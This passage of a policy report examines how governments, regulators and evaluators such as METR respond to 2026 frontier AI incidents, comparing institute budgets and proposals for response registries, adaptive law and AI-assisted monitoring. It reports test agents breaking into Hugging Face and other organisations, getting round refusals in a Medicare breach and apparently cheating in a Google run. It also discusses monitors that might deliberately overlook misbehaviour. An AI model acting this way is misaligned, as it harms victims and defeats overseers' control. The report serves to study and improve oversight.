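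Formal demands took longer. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September, 60 days after the attack began, to request documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports his most serious allegation, that OpenAI knew its agents were going rogue and let the tests continue. METR's investigation didn't establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's report partly supports the allegation by showing that staff knew in May about models reaching the internet, though this doesn't establish that they knew about the attack in July. Hawley will lose his chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so the inquiry may need a new sponsor. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen has already asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information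 they need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the strongest powers of the American bodies involved. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official told Reuters that the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony, including from METR. METR's information and testimony could matter a great deal, because the companies wouldn't let it publish some of the evidence it has seen.

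The FTC enforces consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose" and argues that their developers or users can be responsible. But the direct victim of the July attack was another company, so the FTC would probably have to show that OpenAI put consumers' data at risk or misled consumers about safety. This route is plausible because the FTC has brought cases over poor data protection before.

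Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, relays a report that the FTC's inquiry had been under way for months, and Ferguson's concerns predated the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry therefore shouldn't be counted as a response that took 81 days from the attack. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

Developers already had a legal duty to report incidents to the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so before the news became public, but the European Commission sent its detailed questions 108 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The developers themselves imposed the fastest restrictions by pausing some of their training.

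### Has policy neglected the response?

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers and governments have concentrated on preventing AI incidents and neglected the ability to respond together when prevention fails. Testing models, restricting their use and delaying dangerous releases are all preventive measures. Mengesha considers them worthwhile, but even 99% reliability won't contain every failure. In Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs, a 1% failure rate would have meant 1,410 failures. The actual rate was far lower, but Anthropic's models still broke into three organisations.

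Mengesha attributes the neglect to economic incentives. Everyone benefits from a good emergency response, but the company that slows its work or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, so each company has a reason to leave the job to others. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment to act at a certain point limits their freedom when that point arrives.

Other dangerous fields have dealt with this by agreeing on procedures in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a standard scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and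 government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a bond.

The Medicare case supports much of this argument. OpenAI had no agreed contact in the Australian government, and Services Australia didn't think to call the AI Safety Institute. The "low impact" rating was fair for the stolen data, but it didn't account for the agent finding a way round repeated refusals, which made the breach important. A shared scale for AI incidents could have covered both the data loss and the agent's behaviour.

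Preventive measures even hindered the response at Hugging Face. Its security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. The team switched to an open-weight model it could run itself. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face less restricted access to its models. A plan agreed beforehand could have provided that access on the first day.

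But better coordination wouldn't have removed the longest delay. In the Medicare case, up to 55 of the 98 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a registry of response plans could have shortened only the remaining 43. Anthropic's first incident also went undisclosed for at least three months, and the simplest remedy would have been to make sure beforehand that the tests really were cut off from the internet. Mengesha accepts that monitoring has to come first, since nobody can coordinate a response to an unnoticed incident.

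The registry would also need scarce specialists to write scenarios, compare plans and run drills. A government could carry out part of the idea much more cheaply by specifying who reads a developer's first message, including overnight, and whom that person has to phone next. OpenAI set itself a similarly specific rule after the Hugging Face attack. According to CyberScoop, its staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and unresolved problems will automatically pause the work.

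## How the budgets compare with each other and with the task

Britain's AI Security Institute spends about $88 million a year, more than twice as much as its American, Canadian, Australian and Singaporean counterparts combined. The EU AI Office has fewer than half as many technical staff as the British institute, but it can compel companies to act, which the British institute can't.

### The bodies side by side

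Two published comparisons of the British and American budgets are both roughly right, but they give different ratios because they count American funding differently. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the US center about one-eighth of the British budget, counting only the $10 million that Congress provides. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the American funding. It also counts half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, because the center is spending the loan over two years.

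The table below converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which equates the extra £120 million for the British institute with $161 million. The other conversions use assumed rates of 67 US cents to the Australian dollar, 72 to the Canadian dollar and 74 to the Singapore dollar.

| Body | Yearly budget, US$ million | Staff | Power to compel access | Access to unreleased models | Public output in 2026 |
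|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | 88 (129–142 if the October money lasts three or four years) | More than 100 technical | No | Yes, by agreement; interrupted in September | Astra test results; report on 122 agent runs |
| US center | 10, plus about 5 from the loan | Less than a third of Britain's | No | Yes, by agreement | Model reports until June |
| EU AI Office | Unclear; €46.5 million to set up | About 145, with 35 to 40 or so on frontier models | Yes, since August | Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them | Information requests to more than 30 companies |
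| Canada's institute | 7 | Unclear | No | Unclear | Part in a joint test of agents |
| Singapore's institute | 7 | Unclear | No | Unclear | Co-leader of the same test |
| Australia's institute | 5 | Unclear | No | Unclear | Part in the same test |
| METR | Unclear; $71 million in commitments | About 35 at last count | No | Yes, by invitation | Reports on the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's research speed |

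The EU's €46.5 million was set-up money from existing budgets, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) assumed that it would last five years, which works out to €9.3 million a year. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports a staff of about 145, so the Office would have about €64,000 a year per person, which would barely cover salaries. The Office almost certainly costs more than €9.3 million a year now.

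The US center now has more money a year than the Canadian, Singaporean or Australian institute, but still very little for the country where most of the leading developers are based. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found that the United States had announced the least money of the five governments it compared, but most of the other figures were multi-year totals.

### Money, power and access

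In car safety, one public body has all three. According to AP, America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. It can buy the cars from a dealer, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to test them. No body in the table is in a comparable position.

The US center has skilled staff and access to models, but little influence. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before American export controls took them offline in June. Its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's senior advisers and several business leaders.

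Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, told the center in June to stop issuing public assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The report relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the center stopped publishing because of a political decision that a larger budget wouldn't have changed.

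Money seems to affect what testers find. Transformer notes that documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US center. This isn't conclusive, because the US center does some of its testing in classified settings, and companies may not be free to describe that work.

The EU has legal power but too few specialists. The unit that supervises the most powerful models also went without a permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in the Commission, but hasn't worked directly on AI safety.

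Legal power is also less useful if using it has serious political consequences. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". More engineers would give the Office stronger evidence, but they wouldn't protect it from a trade dispute. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

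The Office could combine these strengths by using its legal power to get access and contracting outsiders to run the tests. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the Office already pays METR for technical help. This would be faster than recruiting another hundred officials, although it would draw on the same small pool of evaluators.

### What to compare the sums with

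The largest available figure is for capital spending. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined 2026 plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion. At that rate, the four companies spend the British institute's yearly budget in a little over an hour. The comparison shows the size of the industry but is almost no help in deciding how much oversight should cost, because most of the money buys data centres and equipment, much of it for serving customers, which a tester does not need to match.

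Comparing growth rates is more informative. The four companies' planned spending was 77% higher than in 2025. The US center's $10 million for fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More computing doesn't require proportionally more testing, but a flat budget buys less each year as salaries rise.

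Developers' own safety spending is a closer comparison because some of it pays for the same kind of work, but few figures are public. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million or more a year alongside Accenture, which is over twice the British institute's budget. The US center's appropriation would cover 20 days of OpenAI's search of its own records for incidents.

These sums are hard to interpret because companies decide for themselves what counts as safety. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell. An outside checker can also be much smaller than the team it checks, as a financial auditor is. If developers had to publish their spending in fixed categories, governments could at least see whether safety spending was keeping up with the rest of the business.

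The budgets of established regulators are the best guide to what serious government supervision costs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received about $944 million for fiscal 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety branch, which doesn't include air traffic control, had roughly $1.7 billion that year. The Food and Drug Administration had about $6.7 billion in fiscal 2023, though that covers food and much else besides medicines.

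The nuclear regulator oversees a little over 90 operating power reactors, so its budget comes to roughly $10 million per reactor. The US center gets about $10 million for all its AI model testing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the nuclear regulator also inspects plants, issues licences, and supervises fuel, waste and medical materials. An AI institute that only tests models needs far less money, but it would need a budget closer to a regulator's if a government gave it similar duties.

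The way these regulators raise money may be easier to copy than the amount they raise. The nuclear regulator recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and it charges by the hour for reviewing their applications, so a complicated reactor design brings in more money to pay for the extra work. Because the law sets the fees, a company can't avoid them by choosing a more lenient inspector.

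These comparisons don't show how large the US center's budget should be. Jay Obernolte wants it to have $100 million a year, slightly more than Britain's institute spends now. His bill includes $20 million. Transformer's sources say House rules allowed no more because appropriators had set a ceiling, so that figure isn't an estimate of what the work costs either.

The government could afford Obernolte's higher figure of $100 million for the center. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular discretionary spending for the departments and agencies it covers, and $100 million is about 0.12% of that.

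### The rising cost of long tasks

A growing budget can still fall behind AI capabilities if each test becomes more expensive. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, an evaluator needs longer tasks and has to pay skilled people to attempt them.

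Suppose an evaluator wants 20 tasks that take 16 hours each. Three people attempt every task, at $100 an hour. These numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not METR's actual costs. The human attempts would cost

20 × 3 × 16 × $100 = $96,000

Tasks ten times as long would cost $960,000. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the evaluator lengthens its tasks to match, the cost after t months is

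C(t) = $96,000 × 2^(t/4)

A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months.

| Months from the start | Length of each task | Cost of the human attempts | Time one person needs, at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | $96,000 | 2 days |
| 13 | 160 hours | $960,000 | 4 weeks |
| 27 | 1,600 hours | $9.6 million | 40 weeks |

After 27 months, one set of tasks would cost almost as much as the US center's yearly appropriation. The wage affects the initial cost but not how fast it grows. At METR's highest advertised salary, about $250 an hour, the initial cost would rise to $240,000. Writing the tasks and running the models would cost extra.

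The time in the last column may matter more than the cost. A 1,600-hour task takes one person 40 weeks, however many others are paid to attempt it, and the time horizon would double more than twice in that period. On these assumptions, the time horizon doubles before anyone finishes a task longer than about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. Evaluators would reach tasks of that length in under two years.

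They have several ways to avoid it. The simplest is sampling, such as having one person attempt each task instead of three. This cuts the cost by two-thirds, but at the assumed growth rate, the cost would return to its original level in a little over six months. Growth would eventually cancel out any other one-off saving too.

Cheaper proxies could also save time. An evaluator could use finished projects whose hours a company had already recorded, or ask experts to estimate how long a task would take. These figures would be less accurate. But ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data suggests that rough estimates may be good enough to follow the trend, though not to determine how capable a particular model is.

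AI-assisted testing is more promising in the long run because its benefits could grow as the models improve. Models could draft tasks, check solutions and read transcripts. But METR's trial and the joint test of agents showed that models are currently poor at designing evaluations and unreliable as graders, so people would still have to check much of their work.

Evaluators can also answer some safety questions without measuring a time horizon. If a regulator wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, it can build that network once and test each new model on it. The cost of such a test rises much more slowly, at least until models break in every time and the regulator needs a harder network.

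### How ready governments are

Governments need to be able to do more than test models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, with contributors from universities, nonprofits and companies, including the Chinese AI developers Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

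The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute or a legal duty to report incidents. They looked for answers in laws, official announcements and other public records up to 31 August 2026. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators in six areas, with five grades from S (highest) to D (lowest). They treat an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". They don't combine the grades into an overall score or rank the countries.

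| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Weakest indicator, and countries with an S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to carry out policy (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing what they do (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
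| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limiting what deployed systems may do (5) |
| Accountability and the wider AI ecosystem | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Countries do best at creating institutions and less well at the practical work those institutions are supposed to do. The researchers attribute the uneven progress in safety research and red teaming to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. Their explanation fits the budgets above, since a government can publish a strategy or name a responsible ministry for little money, but a testing team costs millions every year.

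The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the poorest group, but that group had only three members: Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

In this assessment, a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so a country that publishes little may look less prepared than it is. The grade for resources also doesn't depend on the size of a budget. To earn an A, a country needs a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and one further measure, which could be a published budget of any size or a training programme for civil servants.

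A good grade for monitoring can also be misleading. Sixteen countries had an S or an A for identifying and tracking risks, yet companies were the first to discover every incident described earlier for which the discoverer is known. The grade is based on whether a government has made somebody responsible for monitoring, publishes risk reports and issues warnings. A government can do all three without being able to detect an AI agent breaking into a company's network.

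The low score for incident reporting is more convincing because it matches what happened in the Medicare case. Weak incident reporting may also be one of the cheapest problems to fix, because a law can make developers pay to find and describe their incidents.

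## Arguments that institutions can keep up

Governance institutions may still be able to keep pace with AI, despite their small budgets and slow responses. Some people blame these problems on choices that governments could reverse, by hiring more testers or writing laws that are easier to revise. Others think AI will change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt, or that AI can do much of the work of checking AI systems.

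### Buying capacity

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants $100 million a year for the US center, expects other agencies to use its test results. At a hearing in January 2026, he called the center's evaluations essential for "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Banking and medical regulators have legal powers and know their industries, but they probably can't test frontier models. One well-funded center could do that for all of them. ARI also argues, in a letter to House appropriators, that test methods and standards have to exist before a federal law on AI can work.

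OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for Congress published in June 2026, has the most detailed plan for building this capacity. It would make the center permanent and have its director report to a Cabinet-level official. The center could hire quickly and pay competitively, as the government did for its semiconductor programme, and AI researchers could serve there for short periods. Other agencies would lend it specialists and data, and it would have access to computers cleared for classified work. Once it had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release.

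However, the center couldn't block a release. A developer could release a model despite bad results, as long as it published the findings and its response. If the center missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes Altman's visit to Washington that month as an effort to keep testing voluntary, which doesn't match the blueprint's call for compulsory tests.

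In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique named after the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to test models. Suppose that developers submit 30 models a year and each test occupies a team for six weeks. Two teams could test about 17 of the models, and four could test them all. But if the deadline were 30 days, adding teams would help only if they could divide up each test and finish it sooner.

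The main objection is that hiring takes longer than building the next model. Anthropic launched two models three weeks apart in September. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told the House that it is hard for the government to recruit and that evaluation experts could easily earn more elsewhere. Khan adds that the center would need security clearances and workable rules for sharing classified information. She expects the system of tests, definitions and assessors to take years to build.

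A slow hire can still be a good one, because the same person can test many later models. The delay hurts most when an institute hires for its current workload. If the workload doubles every year and it takes nine months to recruit, clear and train someone, the institute should plan for

2^(9/12) ≈ 1.7

times its present workload. A legislature would have to pay for those posts before the need was obvious, which is politically difficult but possible. The number of developers also helps. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, and thinks a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

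OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal system is in place. Khan warns that if Congress does this before the federal system is ready, states will lose rules that already work, such as California's SB 53. Congress could avoid that by keeping the state laws until the center has shown it can finish its tests on time.

Britain's extra £120 million will help show whether capacity is the bottleneck. If the institute fills its new posts but still tests a smaller share of frontier models before release, money wasn't the main problem. The US center's tests of Anthropic's models had little effect on the June export controls, which is some evidence that influence matters too. But influence doesn't always require legal powers. Transformer notes that the British institute, like the US center, has no legal powers over developers, yet it seems to have more influence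 within its government, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

### Laws that can change

The AI Act's design gives some support to Henna Virkkunen's claim that it can keep up with AI. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whatever technique creates them, so it still covers a developer that invents a new training method. The EU can revise the code of practice without passing a new law, and the Commission can update the computing threshold.

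In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks the US Congress for compulsory rules that are based on what models can do and would "evolve as the technology does". He adds that, after the recent jump in capabilities, OpenAI reconsidered and now supports some California bills it had not previously endorsed. This quick change of position supports the case for laws that can also change.

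Institutions can build change into a rule by agreeing on a trigger in advance. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that stricter access controls, independent review or a suspension should start automatically if a model shows a certain ability or incidents follow a certain pattern. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier designed the scheme for public bodies that use AI and has not tested it, but a regulator could apply similar triggers to developers.

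The time between reviews affects where the trigger should be. If the time horizon doubles every four months, then over *r* months it grows by a factor of

2^(r/4)

If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reviews, 2.8 between six-monthly reviews and 8 between annual ones. A regulator that measures models only at an annual review, and considers a horizon of 160 hours dangerous, would have to set its trigger at 20 hours. With a higher trigger, a model could pass one review and exceed 160 hours before the next. More frequent reviews allow a higher trigger, which restricts fewer harmless models.

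In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, propose that governments decide what results regulation should achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed. Technical decisions would move from parliament to firms that can change their methods quickly.

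California's SB 813, one of the bills OpenAI endorsed, starts from a similar idea, since it would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. In Hadfield and Clark's version, qualified regulators aren't enough, because a company may prefer the most lenient one it can find. The government would need enough expertise to notice leniency, so regulatory markets reduce its need for technical staff but don't remove it. It would also need results it can measure, such as the number of accidents involving delivery robots. For catastrophic risks, it would need a measure that doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe.

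Khan raises a broader problem with adaptive institutions. A body that keeps revising its own standards has a lot of discretion, and the most technically capable party involved, usually a developer, can influence each revision. American agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule, invite comments and justify the result. These steps protect against such influence, but they take time.

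Triggers also depend on measurements that may not exist. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, although both are central to OpenAI's blueprint. Even terms that seem simple can be hard to define. The United States passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later it still had not settled which incidents count. Similarly, the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because standards were late.

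Lawmakers can start with duties that need little new science. Lehane supports requiring developers to notify the victim promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission and accesses, changes or destroys protected material. Investigators might still argue over details, but they wouldn't need to measure the model's general ability. Khan considers public reports on safety practices the easiest requirement to introduce, because California and the EU already provide templates. She would also require companies to file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

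The case for adaptive law would look much weaker if a model crossed an agreed threshold and nobody acted, or if officials raised the threshold just as a major developer approached it. Another test is the code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, a year before the main agent incidents became public. If those incidents turn out to reveal gaps in the code and the EU hasn't fixed them by the end of 2027, it will have moved too slowly despite having the power to revise the code.

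### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society much more slowly than its test scores improve. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant. Before a new ability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product, the product has to satisfy existing regulations, and organisations have to change how they work. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expected this to take decades.

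If he is right, many institutions have far more time than METR's four-month doubling suggests. A hospital regulator has to keep pace with hospitals, which adopt new tools slowly. The regulator can learn from early users and tighten its rules before most patients are affected.

Thompson (2026) discussed the theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 21 May in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. They reported that Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought dangerous abilities could emerge unexpectedly in many fields, which would justify extraordinary measures such as government limits on what companies may release. They conceded that attackers, unlike hospitals, can skip the slow process of adoption. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders,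 and on how well society prepares.

They would rather invest in preparation, or resilience, than restrict models. Restrictions often act on predicted harms, burden companies that make a tool rather than the people who misuse it, and may bypass normal lawmaking. They also doubt that governments could stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the core techniques of AI are widely known and rivals can match leading models within months. But they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time, so their view is compatible with larger budgets for AI safety institutes, though it is also a reason to spend on ordinary security.

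The incidents of 2026 were a harder challenge because the agents caused them during testing. Slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that attacks another company before the model has any customers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest work on safety since the original essay. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

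Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the incidents mainly as security failures. They think known methods of AI control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Control means limiting and monitoring what agents do, so that agents cause little damage even if they have the wrong goals. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would achieve more in control than in alignment research. They want research into better controls for more capable agents, practical tools based on existing research, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do. They are "cautiously optimistic" that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with capability.

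Kapoor and Narayanan also see evidence in these incidents that dangers grow gradually enough for society to respond. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely.

This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Investigators can judge how well agents hide only by studying the ones they have caught, and any that hid better would be missing from the record. Warnings can also arrive late, as they did in the Medicare breach. Good control would help with both problems, because a company can keep records of an agent's network traffic where the agent can't access them.

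Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, that the theory holds unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. After every incident, investigators could also check whether the company was using the known controls properly. If agents repeatedly escaped from companies that were, poor security would no longer be an adequate explanation. A disaster with no smaller incidents before it would also be strong evidence against the idea that society gets time to adapt.

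### Using AI to check AI

Some people expect oversight to grow along with the technology because AI can do a first check of far more agent activity than people could read. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. At five minutes each, one person could read 24,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours, so reading 100 million would take more than 4,000 people a year.

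Lehane sees a larger role for AI in safety work. OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that work on both alignment and capability under human supervision, "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer". The company also monitors the full record of what its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and its blueprint for Congress suggests that outside assessors use AI too. If these methods worked, better models would also improve inspections, and an institute wouldn't have to double its staff whenever capabilities doubled.

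Google tried a small version of this in May 2026, when a few dozen AI agents worked together to build an operating system. The run used 2.6 billion tokens and cost $916.92. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier attempt, so Google added safeguards and ran the task again. The final set-up included an agent to detect and prevent cheating. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues credited Google with reporting the cost but pointed out that it hadn't released the code, the logs or the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the monitoring agent had missed any cheating, or whether the other agents had copied code from the internet.

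AI has done less well at research that requires judgment. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists a discussion of two such case studies titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results are consistent with METR's failure to get useful new evaluations from models.

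Current models are better suited to checking transcripts, though even a good checker makes mistakes. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million runs, and a monitoring model catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. People would read about 10,000 flagged runs instead of a million, but 10 bad runs would go unnoticed. A second monitor that also caught 90%, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would reduce the 10 to one. If both monitors tended to miss the same kinds of runs, the second might catch none of the 10.

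The main weakness of using AI to monitor AI is that the monitor can share the agent's blind spots. METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face agents, for example, was too trusting, and it relied on models similar to those agents. A monitor might even deliberately overlook misbehaviour if it had the same faulty goals as the agent. Using another AI to check the monitor repeats the problem unless some part of the process doesn't depend on trusting a model.

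Evaluators can get that independent check by planting examples of misbehaviour. They write or collect runs in which they know an agent misbehaved, mix them with ordinary runs and count how many of the planted runs the monitor flags. They can also use monitors from different developers and have people read a random sample of the runs that no monitor flagged. These methods give evaluators a measured error rate, although they don't show that a monitor will catch a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

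Planted examples would also show whether AI-assisted oversight was failing. If newer monitors missed a growing share of them as agents became better at hiding what they did, oversight would be falling behind, however many transcripts it covered. An institute with a small staff could run this test every few months if developers let it plant the examples in their real monitoring systems and keep the answers secret.

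## Arguments for slowing development, or for light oversight

Two opposed groups doubt that larger institutions are the answer to fast-moving AI. One group, which now includes the heads of some leading AI companies, wants developers to slow down until institutions can keep up. The other wants oversight to stay light because it expects new rules to hold back American companies and do little for safety.

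### Why more money may not be enough

Laws take years to pass and enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that political institutions move very slowly compared with AI. In only four years, he writes, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

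Slower development would help even an institution that never got faster. Suppose it takes nine months to recruit and train a tester. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold before that person starts work. At half that speed, the time horizon would roughly double.

Slower development would also ease the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Researchers could learn more about one generation of models before the next arrived. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They had no proof either way, and released the models with extra safeguards. Those safeguards were a fairly small burden, but blocking a release on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

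Policymakers also have trouble seeing how fast AI is improving. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that the year's biggest advances were in coding agents, which most politicians and journalists never use, while ordinary chatbot users noticed little change. By late 2026, some of the evidence of progress was in unreleased models, which the public couldn't see.

### AI that speeds up AI research

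A governance institute grows by recruiting people, whereas an AI company can use its newest model to help develop the next one as soon as training ends. If that speeds up AI research, developers could get further ahead of their overseers even if the overseers' budgets rise quickly.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. But Infobae reports that METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and that the total speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI's share may have grown recently.

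In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. According to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

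METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in this finding. Experts had already underestimated the acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Because most of this work happens before there is a product to regulate, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends safeguards inside the company. Developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems when AI does much of the work, and they should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power. An outside inspector could check both, but only with access to the company's research as well as its finished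 models.

### When evaluators are outmatched

Overseers may eventually fail to understand what they are testing, even if there are many of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements, ranging from the use of sentencing software in American courts to frontier developers' voluntary promises.

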